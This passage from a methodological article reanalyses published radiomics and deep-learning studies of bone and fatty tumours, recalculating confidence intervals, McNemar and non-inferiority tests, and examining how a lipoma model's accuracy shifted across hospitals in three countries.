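Other figures in the same entry do suggest repeated runs. The review gives the accuracy as 0.765 ± 0.020 and says the second number is a standard deviation. With 34 patients, chance differences in who was included would produce a standard deviation of about 0.073, more than three times as large. The 0.020 must therefore measure something else, most likely how much the result varied between runs.

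Averaging over runs does not explain why the ratios disagree, however, because an average accuracy is still the weighted average of the average sensitivity and specificity. Counts of 17 and 10 make 27 correct answers out of 34, or 0.794, while the listed accuracy corresponds to 26. Groups of 29 and 5 would nearly fit, but that would be an unusual mix. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Radiomics for predicting sensitivity to neoadjuvant chemotherapy in osteosarcoma*, put the share of patients who respond, meaning that at least 90% of the tumour is dead, at 30% to 60%.

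The result has not led to a test that doctors can use. A more recent study, *Predicting resistance to neoadjuvant chemotherapy in osteosarcoma using machine learning*, reports that nearly half of patients respond poorly and that no validated biomarker can yet identify them in advance.

### Fifty lipoma patients who were probably 26

Foreman, Llorián-Salvador and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Evaluation of MR-Based Radiogenomic Models to Differentiate Atypical Lipomatous Tumors*, trained radiomics models to tell atypical lipomatous tumours (ALTs) from lipomas. The reference standard was tissue examination plus a test for extra copies of the MDM2 gene, which are typical of ALTs. The training set had 257 patients from Munich, and the external test set had 50 from Freiburg, 20 with an ALT and 30 with a lipoma.

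The best model, which combined three types of MRI image, had an AUC of 0.88 with a published interval of 0.85 to 0.91. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a much wider interval, 0.77 to 0.99, for groups of 20 and 30. The model's sensitivity was 70% and its specificity 81%. No whole number out of 30 lipomas gives 81%, because 24 correct is 80% and 25 correct is 83%.

A specificity of 81% matches 13 of 16 lipomas. The sensitivities and specificities of all eight models that used the three images together fit a test set of 26 patients, 10 with ALTs and 16 with lipomas. Those of the models that used only age, sex and tumour location fit all 50 patients. The difference is probably due to missing images. In Munich, 16 of Peeken and colleagues' 59 patients lacked at least one of the two images that the combined model needed. If so, the best model found 7 of 10 ALTs, and the exact interval for its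 sensitivity is 35% to 93%.

The published interval can also be recalculated from the reported standard deviation. Foreman and colleagues repeated a three-fold cross-validation 50 times, which gave 150 runs per type of model, and used the 150 best sets of training options for the external test. They report each AUC as a mean with an interval and a standard deviation, which is 0.07 for the best model. Dividing that standard deviation by the square root of 26 and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.027, and 0.88 ± 0.027 rounds to 0.85 to 0.91. The same calculation reproduces the published limits for all eight models that used the three images and, with 50 in place of 26, for the four models without images.

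Dividing a standard deviation by the square root of 26, the number of patients, is appropriate when it comes from 26 separate measurements of the same quantity. Here the standard deviation seems to describe AUCs from different runs, each of which already used all the patients. The result measures neither how much the AUC depends on which patients were tested nor how much it varies between runs.

The smaller test set also affects the comparison with doctors. Foreman and colleagues conclude that the model was more accurate than three radiology residents, who got 60%, 70% and 70% of the tumours right. The residents read all 50 scans, whereas the model's 76% appears to come from 20 of 26 patients, for which the Wilson interval is 58% to 89%. A fair comparison would score the residents on the same 26. (The resident with 60% did no better in accuracy than someone who called all 50 tumours lipomas,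 yet that resident found 11 of the 20 ALTs. The trivial rule is a useful check, but a reader can be misled by it when missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm.)

### Repeating the training adds no patients

Peeken and colleagues report a wide interval and a narrow one, and explain how they calculated each. For the Munich test, they resampled the patients and got an interval of 0.56 to 0.93. They then pooled the patients from both cities and ran three-fold cross-validation 100 times, which gave an AUC of 0.79 with an interval of 0.78 to 0.80.

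The second interval shows how stable the average is when researchers split the same patients differently. If it is an interval for the mean of the runs, it narrows with every extra run, and enough runs can make it as narrow as researchers like. A new group of patients could still give a very different AUC.

The next table sets the published intervals beside rough ones from Hanley and McNeil's formula, cut off at 1.

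| Test | Patients with and without the condition | AUC | Published interval | Hanley–McNeil interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeken and colleagues, Munich | 5 and 38 | 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.93 | 0.49 to 1 |
| Peeken and colleagues, both cities | up to 16, and about 123 | 0.79 | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.93 |
| Guo and colleagues, prospective | 6 and 6 | 0.82 | 0.50 to 0.97 | 0.57 to 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 23 and 11 | 0.84 | 0.79 to 0.88 | 0.71 to 0.97 |
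| Foreman and colleagues | 10 and 16 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.91 | 0.73 to 1 |

Guo and colleagues' interval is the only published one here that is about as wide as the formula suggests. Its limits match the Clopper–Pearson limits for 9.83 successes in 12 attempts, as if the AUC were a proportion of the 12 patients instead of the 36 pairs. This method is incorrect for an AUC, but it happens to give a reasonable answer with two equal groups of six. The lower limit, 0.501, is almost exactly the 0.5 expected from random scoring.

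Like the Wald interval, the formula can give upper limits above 1, and three had to be cut off at 1. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting back avoids this, and gives 0.45 to 0.96 for Guo and colleagues' 12 patients.

Papers still report narrow intervals from cross-validation. *Can radiomics outperform radiologists in predicting Ewing sarcoma response to neoadjuvant chemotherapy* covers 96 patients with this bone cancer. The abstract describes the best radiomics model, with an AUC of 0.62 (0.59 to 0.65), as surpassing the best model built on radiologists' readings, at 0.58 (0.56 to 0.60). Even if half of the 96 patients had responded, the formula would give an interval of about 0.51 to 0.73 for the radiomics model. Chance could easily produce the 0.04 difference between the models.

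### How the bootstrap works, and where it fails

Peeken and colleagues calculated their wider interval with the bootstrap, which needs no formula for the standard error. The computer draws 43 patients at random from the 43 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the AUC for this sample and repeats the procedure, in their case 1,000 times. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, sorts the 1,000 AUCs, cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5%, and takes the range of the rest as the interval.

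The bootstrap uses the test patients to represent the population. This works well with many patients, but five responders represent all responders poorly. Each of the five is missing from about 36% of the resamples, and a few resamples in 1,000 contain no responder at all, which leaves the AUC undefined unless the software resamples responders and non-responders separately. More important, no resample can contain a responder unlike the five. If no Munich patient had a tumour that looked unchanged on MRI but was almost entirely dead, the bootstrap cannot account for such a patient.

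The problem is clearest when the result is perfect. If all five responders had scored higher than all 38 others, every resample would also have an AUC of 1, and the bootstrap interval would run from 1 to 1. For the same reason, the bootstrap interval for a sensitivity of 20 out of 20 has no width, like the Wald interval.

The "basic" bootstrap flips the percentile interval around the estimate. If the AUC is 0.90 and the percentile limits are 0.70 and 0.98, the basic limits are 0.82 and 1.10, which wrongly puts the longer side of the interval above the estimate. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap adjusts the percentile cut-offs for bias and skew in the resampled values.

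### A test of interval methods on 24 imaging tasks

In their January 2026 study, André and colleagues measured how these methods perform on medical images. Twelve of their 24 tasks involved classification, and the other 12 involved outlining a structure such as a tumour or a blood vessel. They had 19 trained models for each kind of task, which made 456 combinations of model and task.

Earlier comparisons mostly used data simulated from textbook distributions. André and colleagues found that, with minor exceptions, such distributions did not fit the models' results. They therefore fitted smooth curves to each model's actual results and drew their artificial test sets from those curves, usually 10,000 sets at each sample size. The sample sizes ranged from 10 to 250 cases, and up to 5,000 in some comparisons.

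The percentile bootstrap was the most reliable method across all settings, and the basic bootstrap was nearly always the worst. The BCa bootstrap did better than the percentile bootstrap for the AUC in small samples, but it failed badly for the median of outlining scores, where its coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) fell as the samples grew. Some methods have guaranteed coverage at any sample size, but one of these typically gave intervals more than three times as wide as the usual ones.

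In a typical combination of model and task, percentile bootstrap intervals for the AUC contained the true value at least 92.5% of the time with about 25 cases. The intervals were wide, however, and even 1,000 cases did not narrow them to 0.05. Balanced accuracy needed about 150 cases to reach a coverage of 94%, three times as many as accuracy. This is awkward for studies like Peeken and colleagues', because balanced accuracy exposes a trivial rule but needs more patients than accuracy for a reliable interval.

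In classification, with 50 cases and the percentile bootstrap, every severe failure for accuracy came from a test set in which one group was much larger than the other, as did 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy. The Munich test set was also unbalanced, with five responders among 43 patients, so its interval of 0.56 to 0.93 is probably too narrow as well.

André and colleagues chose to study models that had finished training, and they treat variation between training runs as a separate question. That variation is worth reporting, because a method whose AUC changes a lot from run to run is hard to rely on, but it should be labelled separately. They mention Hanley and McNeil's formula without testing it, so it is best used as a quick check. If a published interval is several times narrower than the one the formula gives, the most likely reason is that the published interval measures something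 other than the chance variation in which patients were tested.

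## Comparing a model with radiologists on 57 CT scans

In *A deep learning model for classification of chondroid tumors on CT images*, Gassert, Lang and colleagues (2025) compared a neural network with four radiologists in classifying enchondromas, atypical cartilaginous tumours (ACTs) and high-grade chondrosarcomas. They report no significant difference between the model and any of the four in telling enchondromas from ACTs, and describe the model's performance as comparable to that of experienced specialists. But the model classified only 32.4% of the enchondromas as benign, compared with 76.5% for the most experienced radiologist.

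The researchers developed the network on 244 patients from one Munich university hospital and tested it on 100 patients from the city's other university hospital. The network's input is the one slice of each scan with the largest area of tumour, cropped around an outline that radiologists drew. Its output is a single number, with training targets of 0 for an enchondroma, 0.5 for an ACT and 1 for a high-grade chondrosarcoma. The four readers were two residents with four years of experience, a fellowship-trained radiologist with ten and an attending radiologist (a senior specialist) with 30.

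The reference standard was the consensus of a tumour board of pathologists, radiologists and surgeons. The board also looked at the scans, so its diagnoses may lean towards radiologists' readings. Every patient had a biopsy, which probably excluded the most obvious enchondromas and made the task harder for both the model and the radiologists.

### Rebuilding the counts

Gassert and colleagues' patient table lists 16 enchondromas, 34 ACTs and 50 high-grade tumours in the external test set, but their text gives 35 ACTs and 49 high-grade tumours. Neither set of counts fits the results. A specificity of 32.4% is impossible with 16 enchondromas, because 5 of 16 is 31.3% and 6 of 16 is 37.5%. It fits 11 of 34, and the sensitivity of 91.3% fits 21 of 23.

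Those groups add up to 57 scans and reproduce the model's positive predictive value (21/44 = 0.477), negative predictive value (11/13 = 0.846) and accuracy (32/57 = 0.561), as well as the same ratios for all four radiologists. The comparisons involving high-grade tumours imply a third group of 43, for a total of 100. The figure of 57 is therefore derived, and only the researchers can explain why it disagrees with their patient table.

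| Reader | ACTs flagged (of 23) | Enchondromas cleared (of 34) | AUC | Published p-value against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 21 | 11 | 0.816 | |
| First resident | 22 | 16 | 0.812 | 0.96 |
| Second resident | 21 | 23 | 0.872 | 0.33 |
| Fellowship-trained radiologist | 22 | 22 | 0.868 | 0.41 |
| Attending radiologist | 22 | 26 | 0.919 | 0.82 |

The model classified 44 of the 57 tumours as ACTs. It was right about 32 tumours, two fewer than if it had called every one an enchondroma. Gassert and colleagues write that ACTs need curettage, an operation to scrape out the tumour, whereas enchondromas usually need no surgery. If doctors had relied on the model alone, 23 people with a benign tumour might have had an unnecessary operation, compared with eight if they had followed the attending.

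### Paired scans and McNemar's test

The model and the attending read the same scans, so their results are paired. An enchondroma that both cleared or both flagged gives no information about which of them is better, so McNemar's test uses only the scans on which they disagreed.

Suppose the model and the attending made their mistakes independently of each other. The 34 enchondromas would then divide roughly like this:

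| | Attending clears | Attending flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clears | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Model flags | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Total | 26 | 8 | 34 |

They disagree on 21 scans, and the attending is right on 18 of them. If the two had the same true specificity, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split of 18 to 3 or more uneven, in either direction, would then be 0.15%. This is the exact version of the test. A quicker version divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, 15/√21 = 3.27, and looks up the result on a normal curve.

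When there are few disagreements, the versions of McNemar's test can lead to different conclusions. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe a study of 21 children in which an airway problem appeared in seven after a stem cell transplant and disappeared in one. The quick version gives p = 0.034 and the exact one p = 0.070. They calculated how often each version would wrongly find a difference in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test did so 2% of the time on average, which is needlessly cautious. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. It gives p = 0.039 for the 21 children, and its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in the scenarios they tested.

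### A gap of 15 enchondromas

Gassert and colleagues do not publish the paired table, so readers can't tell exactly how much the errors overlapped, but the totals set limits. The attending flagged only eight enchondromas, so the model was right where the attending was wrong at most eight times. The attending also cleared 15 more enchondromas than the model, so the attending was right where the model was wrong between 15 and 23 times.

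| Model right, attending wrong | Attending right, model wrong | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.00006 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.0015 |
| 8 | 23 | 0.011 |

The attending's specificity on these scans was significantly higher than the model's, however their errors overlapped. The p-value is at most about 0.011, even with the most cautious test and the least favourable overlap. Multiplying it by four, a strict correction for testing four readers, gives 0.043, which is still below 0.05.

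The other readers' results are less clear. The exact p-value lies between 0.0005 and 0.058 for the second resident and between 0.001 and 0.080 for the fellowship-trained radiologist, so both were probably better than the model at correctly classifying enchondromas. The first resident correctly classified only five more than the model, a difference that could not be significant in the exact test however much their correct cases overlapped. The model and the attending differed by only one in the number of ACTs they detected, and the exact p-value for sensitivity is 1.

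### What the published p-values compare

Gassert and colleagues write that they used "McNeil's test". They may mean McNemar's test, or the method that Hanley and McNeil published for comparing two AUCs from the same patients. They probably compared AUCs, because the p-values fall as the differences in AUC grow. The p-value is 0.96 for the first resident, whose AUC differs from the model's by 0.004, 0.41 for the reader whose AUC is 0.052 higher than the model's, and 0.33 for the reader whose AUC is 0.056 higher.

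The attending's p-value does not fit this pattern, because it is the second highest of the four (0.82) even though the gap of 0.103 is the largest. The second resident's and the fellowship-trained radiologist's results both imply a standard error of about 0.06 for the difference. With that standard error, a gap of 0.103 would give a p-value between 0.08 and 0.09, so 0.82 may be a misprint for 0.082. The 95% interval for the difference would then run from the model's AUC being 0.22 below the attending's to 0.01 above it. The claim of no difference therefore rests on an AUC comparison that could not rule out a large gap.

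Comparing AUCs also tends to favour the model, because it gives a score on a fine scale while the radiologists appear to have chosen among three answers (enchondroma, ACT or high-grade). This assumption reproduces all four readers' published AUCs for this comparison. In that reconstruction, the attending classified 26 of the 34 enchondromas as benign, six as ACT and two as high-grade. An ROC curve built from three answers has only two points between its ends, joined by straight lines, and the area under it is usually smaller than the same reader would achieve with a finer scale.

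### Moving the threshold

The model's low specificity may be due only to where its threshold was set. Gassert and colleagues do not state how they set it, and a higher threshold would correctly classify more enchondromas but miss more ACTs. Comparing AUCs avoids this problem because an AUC does not depend on any one threshold.

Changing the model's threshold could not make it match the attending on both sensitivity and specificity. To flag 22 of the 23 ACTs, as the attending did, the model would need a lower threshold, at which it would clear at most 11 enchondromas. If the model's scores for ACTs and enchondromas followed normal curves with equal spread, its AUC of 0.816 would give a sensitivity of about 71%, or 16 of the 23 ACTs, at the attending's specificity of 76.5%.

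The model could do better if its scores have an unusual distribution. The published AUC does not rule out a threshold at which the model flags 21 ACTs and clears 26 enchondromas, which would be nearly as good as the attending. The researchers could check this on their ROC curve, but a threshold chosen on these 57 scans would then need testing on other patients, like the threshold in the Graz study.

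The right threshold can change in practice. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently at two UK screening services in 2023, with thresholds set on data from 2016. It recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of the women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the system ranked women equally well, but its threshold recalled far too many. Raising the threshold lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human reader's 4.7% at each service. Resetting a threshold is legitimate, but it required new data, and the accuracy at the new threshold is what matters to patients.

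Gassert and colleagues' hardest task was separating ACTs from high-grade chondrosarcomas. The model recognised 23 of the 43 high-grade tumours and 14 of the 23 ACTs, while the attending recognised 37 high-grade tumours and 6 ACTs (all four counts are derived). The attending found more of the cancers by calling most ACTs high-grade too, so the two differed mainly in how they traded missed cancers against false alarms. The AUCs were 0.64 for the model and 0.56 for the attending, both close to chance. At its threshold, the model would have classified almost half of the high-grade cancers as something less dangerous.

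### The opposite reading in Graz

Joham and colleagues in Graz also had a non-significant result, but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Their network found 20 of 23 ACTs, and radiomics using the network's outlines found 18 (p = 0.38). They attribute the lack of significance to the small sample and call the difference of 9 percentage points "highly clinically relevant".

The observed gap is two of the 23 ACTs. A true gap of that size would matter, because it would mean about nine more ACTs found in every 100. On AUC the order is reversed, with 0.92 for radiomics on the same outlines and 0.90 for the network, but that difference is not significant either (p = 0.52). Fagerland and colleagues calculated how many pairs a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Averaged over their scenarios, the mid-p test needed 43 pairs for a true difference of 25 points and about 104 for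 15 points. With 23 ACTs, a study would usually miss a real 9-point advantage, and two equally good tools could easily differ by two patients.

A p-value above 0.05 can occur when two groups are practically the same or when there is too little data to tell. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes two small groups of people whose heart rates do not differ significantly (p = 0.28). If a difference of three beats a minute is too small to matter, the data cannot show that the true difference is that small. Larger groups with a non-significant difference can show it, because their confidence interval is narrow enough to fit between −3 and +3. For the same reason, the Munich result does not establish that the model equals the attending, and the Graz result does not establish that the network beats radiomics.

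### A margin and an interval for the difference

A clinic usually needs to know whether the tool is worse than the doctor by more than the clinic can accept. To find out, researchers choose a non-inferiority margin before they see the results, then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between tool and doctor. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, a 2026 study of heart-attack diagnosis, defines the AI as non-inferior if the lower end of the 95% interval for AI minus clinician is above −5 points, for sensitivity and for specificity.

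McNemar's test assumes that the model and the radiologists are equally good, and a small study often provides too little evidence to reject that assumption. A non-inferiority test assumes instead that the model is worse by at least the margin, so a small study often fails to show non-inferiority. Showing equivalence requires ruling out a large difference in both directions.

The interval has to allow for pairing. Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, collect 13 formulas for the purpose. One of the simpler ones, by Bonett and Price, adds two imaginary patients, one for each direction of disagreement. With c for the patients whom only the model got right, b for those whom only the doctor got right and n for all the patients, the interval is

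(c − b)/(n + 2) ± 1.96/(n + 2) × √(b + c + 2 − (b − c)²/(n + 2))

In Munich, the model flagged 21 of 23 ACTs and the attending flagged 22. If the ACT that the attending missed was one of the two that the model missed, then b is 1, c is 0 and n is 23. The interval is centred on −1/25, or −4 points. The square root is √(3 − 0.04) = 1.72, and multiplying it by 1.96/25 gives a half-width of 13.5 points. The interval runs from −17 to +9 points, so the model could be finding 17 fewer ACTs per 100 than the attending. If the two missed different ACTs, b is 2 and c is 1, and the interval widens to −21 to +13. The study does not show non-inferiority with a margin of 5 or even 10 points, although the difference is a single patient and the McNemar p-value is 1.

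Even if the model and the attending had given the same answer for all 23 ACTs, the formula would give a range of −11 to +11 points, too wide to meet a 5-point margin. If the two had the same true sensitivity but disagreed on 10% of ACTs, a study would need about 314 ACTs for an 80% chance of meeting that margin.

On specificity, by contrast, the model is worse than the attending by more than a 10-point margin in this sample. With 34 enchondromas and the overlap most favourable to the model, the interval for model minus attending is −70 to −13 points, entirely below −10.

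Any such conclusion depends on the margin. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a 2025 study of MRI, the model had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.95. The researchers had set the margin at −0.1 and the lower limit for the difference was −0.078, so they concluded that the model was non-inferior. With a margin of −0.05, the same data would not have supported that conclusion. Tomek and colleagues suggest that researchers ask what smallest difference would change clinical practice, then state and justify the answer prominently. For cartilage tumours, the answer depends on how dangerous a missed ACT is.

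Kelly and colleagues had enough patients to apply the rule properly. They compared the mammography system with the first human reader on 115,973 women, of whom 2,001 had cancer, using a 5-point margin fixed in advance. Sensitivity was 54.1% for the system and 43.7% for the reader. Specificity was 94.3% and 95.2%, a difference within the margin. But among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the system's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower than the reader's, with an interval of −16 to 0, and it failed the test. A difference of 4.8 points is consistent with one cancer in 21 (derived), and at the study's overall rate of cancer this group would include about 20. Despite its size, the trial therefore had about as much information on sensitivity in this subgroup as the Munich study has on ACTs.

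### Claims of outperformance in 347 papers

Researchers who develop new methods more often claim to beat a rival than to equal one. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined such claims in 126 papers on image classification and 221 on segmentation (outlining structures), all from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% claimed that the new method outperformed others, usually by printing the best score in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers backed the claim with a significance test.

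For each paper with enough data, the team calculated the probability of a false claim, meaning the probability that the second-ranked method was actually at least as good as the first. This cannot exceed 50%, because the first method scored higher. The calculation is Bayesian with a flat prior and, like McNemar's test, depends on how many images each method classified correctly that the other did not.

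The formula also works for the two Graz tools, with the 23 ACTs as the test images. The probability that radiomics is at least as sensitive as the network is between 13% and 25%, depending on how their errors overlapped. The network is probably more sensitive than radiomics at the chosen thresholds, but the evidence is weak.

Papers almost never report the overlap, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other data. They ran five types of network on 12 classification tasks and found that two networks were typically both right on 67% of the images. Assuming that overlap, the probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them. For segmentation, they used the correlation between the methods' scores, and the probability was above 5% in 53% of the papers and above 30% in 25%.

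These percentages are the shares of papers whose claim has more than a 5% chance of being false, so they do not mean that 86% of the claims are false. They cover only the 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers that reported a separate test set, its size and comparable scores for two methods.

The assumption about overlap probably makes the classification results look somewhat worse than they are. Two methods with accuracies of 90% and 89% must both be right on at least 79% of the images, so an overlap of 67% is impossible. In such cases the team used the nearest possible value, here 79%, which implies that the two methods never fail on the same image, although in practice both often fail on difficult images.

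On 500 images, the 79% figure gives a false-claim probability of about 31%. If both methods were right on 88% of the images and disagreed on only 15, the probability would still be about 10%. The team reached the same general conclusion when it checked higher and lower overlap.

The median difference between the two best methods was also very small, at 0.01 in both accuracy and the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines match. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that supporting a gain of 0.01 would take a test set at least eight times larger for classification, or about 4,000 images, and about ten times larger for segmentation, or about 620. André and colleagues also found that segmentation needs fewer images than classification.

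Tumour researchers make similar comparisons with much smaller test sets. Ma, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors*, compared their network with six established ones on 50 test patients, 12 of whom had a malignant tumour. Theirs had the highest accuracy, at 92%, and found 11 of the 12 malignant tumours, with an interval for sensitivity of 61.5% to 99.8%. They caution that the estimates carry substantial uncertainty, although their title contains the word "improves". With 50 patients, one more correct answer raises accuracy by two percentage points, twice the median gain in the conference papers.

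## A lipoma model tested in three countries

Researchers have tested most of the tools described so far on at most one group of outside patients, so nobody knows how much their accuracy would change at the next hospital. There is more evidence for a radiomics model from the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, which separates lipomas from atypical lipomatous tumours (ALTs) on MRI. Vos, Starmans and colleagues developed it on 116 Dutch patients (*Radiomics approach to distinguish between well differentiated liposarcomas and lipomas on MRI*, 2019). Spaanderman, Hakkesteegt and colleagues rebuilt it on the same patients and tested it on 150 patients in the United States, 208 in the United Kingdom and 86 recruited prospectively in Rotterdam (*Multi-center external validation of an automated method segmenting and differentiating atypical lipomatous*, 2024). The AUC was 0.83 in the development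 group, 0.74 in the US, 0.86 in the UK and 0.89 in the prospective group. Spaanderman is also the first author of the 2025 review of AI tools for these tumours.

### The gene test behind the labels

Doctors can leave a lipoma alone unless it bothers the patient, but they usually advise surgery for an atypical lipomatous tumour (ALT). When MRI cannot show which one a patient has, doctors take a biopsy and test it for extra copies of the MDM2 gene. The usual method is fluorescence in situ hybridisation (FISH), in which glowing probes attach to the gene so that a pathologist can count the copies.

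Examining the cells alone is less reliable than also testing the gene. In *Lessons learnt from MDM2 fluorescence in situ hybridisation*, 75 of 439 fatty tumours had extra copies of the MDM2 gene, and pathologists had at first seen no abnormal cells in 17 of the 75. Both Rotterdam studies therefore accepted only patients with a gene test result. This made the labels more reliable but also affected which patients entered the studies.

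### Outlines and 1,000 candidate pipelines

The model needs an outline of the tumour, which a clinic has no time to draw by hand. Spaanderman and colleagues trained nnU-Net, the program that the Graz researchers also used, to draw it on a T1-weighted MRI scan. A clinician who did not know the diagnoses graded each outline and accepted 345 of the 444 (78%). For 97 others, the clinician clicked on six points at the edges of the tumour and a second program redrew the outline. Thirteen of those still needed correction by hand. (The published counts leave two patients unaccounted for.)

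Software then computed 564 features of each tumour's brightness, shape and texture. It randomly drew 1,000 pipelines, or procedures for turning these features into a prediction. Each pipeline specified which features to keep, whether to rebalance the two groups, which of eight types of classifier to train and with what settings. The software scored the pipelines on the training patients and averaged the predictions of the best 100. In 2019 Vos and colleagues compared 100,000 pipelines and combined the best 50.

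With so many recipes and so few patients, some recipes will score well by luck. To guard against this, Vos and colleagues split the 116 patients at random 100 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They repeated the whole search inside each training part, so the test patients had no influence on the choice of recipes for that round.

### Results in four groups

Spaanderman and colleagues compared the model with two radiologists, one with a year of experience and one with eight, who saw every available image and the patient's age and sex. The researchers also trained a model on tumour volume alone. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

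| Patients | Reader | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, development: 58 ALTs, 58 lipomas | Radiomics model | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.90) | 71% (59 to 84) | 78% (67 to 89) |
| | Volume alone | 0.83 (0.74 to 0.92) | 67% (53 to 81) | 87% (75 to 99) |
| United States: 76 ALTs, 74 lipomas | Radiomics model | 0.74 (0.66 to 0.82) | 75% (65 to 85) | 57% (45 to 68) |
| | Volume alone | 0.68 (0.60 to 0.77) | 59% (47 to 70) | 62% (51 to 73) |
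| | First radiologist | 0.79 (0.74 to 0.84) | 80% (72 to 89) | 62% (49 to 76) |
| | Second radiologist | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.86) | 83% (74 to 91) | 51% (36 to 67) |
| United Kingdom: 76 ALTs, 132 lipomas | Radiomics model | 0.86 (0.80 to 0.92) | 75% (65 to 85) | 85% (79 to 91) |
| | Volume alone | 0.82 (0.76 to 0.88) | 68% (57 to 79) | 85% (78 to 91) |
| | First radiologist | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.91) | 80% (73 to 88) | 78% (75 to 81) |
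| | Second radiologist | 0.86 (0.79 to 0.93) | 87% (80 to 93) | 73% (68 to 77) |
| Rotterdam, prospective: 23 ALTs, 63 lipomas | Radiomics model | 0.89 (0.83 to 0.96) | 74% (55 to 92) | 89% (81 to 97) |
| | Volume alone | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.92) | 48% (27 to 69) | 87% (79 to 96) |
| | First radiologist | 0.82 (0.74 to 0.90) | 75% (58 to 92) | 79% (69 to 88) |
| | Second radiologist | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.91) | 79% (69 to 90) | 81% (66 to 96) |

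The group sizes come from the paper's patient table. The abstract gives the share of ALTs in the US as 54%, but 76 of 150 is 51%.

Some of the published confidence intervals for the radiologists are too narrow. The first radiologist's specificity in the UK was 78% on 132 lipomas, which gives a Wilson interval of 70% to 84%, more than twice as wide as the published one.

The model's sensitivity hardly changed between the test groups. It flagged 57 of 76 ALTs in the US, 57 of 76 in the UK and 17 of 23 in the prospective group (all counts in this paragraph are derived). Most of the difference between the groups was in specificity. The model ruled out ALT in only 42 of 74 lipomas in the US, compared with 112 of 132 in the UK and 56 of 63 in the prospective group. Something about the American lipomas, or their scans, made them look more like ALTs.

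### How much of the change is chance

The AUCs in the US and the UK differ by 0.12, with a rough 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.22, using standard errors from Hanley and McNeil's formula. A test of whether all three new groups could share one true AUC gives p = 0.02 (derived). The gap in specificity is clearer, at 28 points with an interval of 15 to 41. Chance may have exaggerated the fall in the US, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

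The prospective AUC of 0.89 is 0.06 above the development figure, but the interval for that difference runs from about −0.06 to +0.18. With 23 atypical lipomatous tumours, a model that performed no better than before could easily have produced this result.

### Who had the gene test

Spaanderman and colleagues started from 806 patients and excluded 328 because they had no gene test result or had another disease. They suspect that US hospitals ordered the test mainly when a tumour was hard to diagnose. If so, requiring a gene test removed many plain lipomas, which the model would have easily classified as benign. They say their data can neither confirm nor reject this.

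Figures from the US group that supplied the scans make this explanation plausible. Of 246 patients who had surgery for a fatty tumour, pathologists ran the test on 116, and 57 of these (49%) had an ALT. Only 13 of the other 130 (10%) had one (derived). Pathologists there used the test when they were unsure from the tissue, so the tested lipomas were probably not typical. But a lipoma that looks doubtful under the microscope may not look doubtful on MRI, so the figures cannot prove the explanation.

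The two radiologists also did worse in the US than in the UK, clearing 62% and 51% of the American lipomas compared with 78% and 73% of the British ones. This suggests the American patients were harder to diagnose, since a fault specific to the software would not affect radiologists reading the same scans.

### Differences in case mix

Patients differ between hospitals because of referral as well as selection. *Fat-containing soft-tissue tumors* (Savarese, Papalexis and colleagues, 2026) summarises European guidance that doctors should refer people to a sarcoma centre if they have any deep fatty tumour of the trunk or limbs, or a superficial one larger than 10 cm. A centre whose local doctors follow this advice closely will see different lipomas from one that also receives small, superficial lumps.

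The AUC compares one ALT with one lipoma at a time, so a change in the share of ALTs does not by itself change it. It can change if different kinds of ALTs or lipomas are tested.

| | Development | United States | United Kingdom | Prospective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median volume of ALTs | 430 ml | 453 ml | 467 ml | 331 ml |
| Median volume of lipomas | 154 ml | 229 ml | 104 ml | 90 ml |
| Tumours in the leg | 52% | 63% | 46% | 44% |
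| AUC of volume alone | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of age, sex and location | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The median ALT was about 4.5 times as large as the median lipoma in the UK but only twice as large in the US, so size separated the two groups less well there. Of the 21 features that differed significantly between ALTs and lipomas in the development group, 14 describe shape, a category that includes volume.

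The last row helps to explain the prospective result. A model that used only age, sex and tumour location rose from 0.74 in the development group to 0.87 in the prospective one. Better imaging could not have caused the rise, because the model never used the scan, so ALTs and lipomas in the prospective group must have differed more in age, sex or location, by chance or through referral. However, the radiologists did not find the prospective patients easier than the British ones, so the evidence is mixed.

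The prospective patients also came from the hospital that supplied the training data, so only the American and British groups are external validation. Recruiting patients in advance avoids some of the selection bias that affects stored scans, and the results show that the model still worked on later patients.

### Differences between scanners

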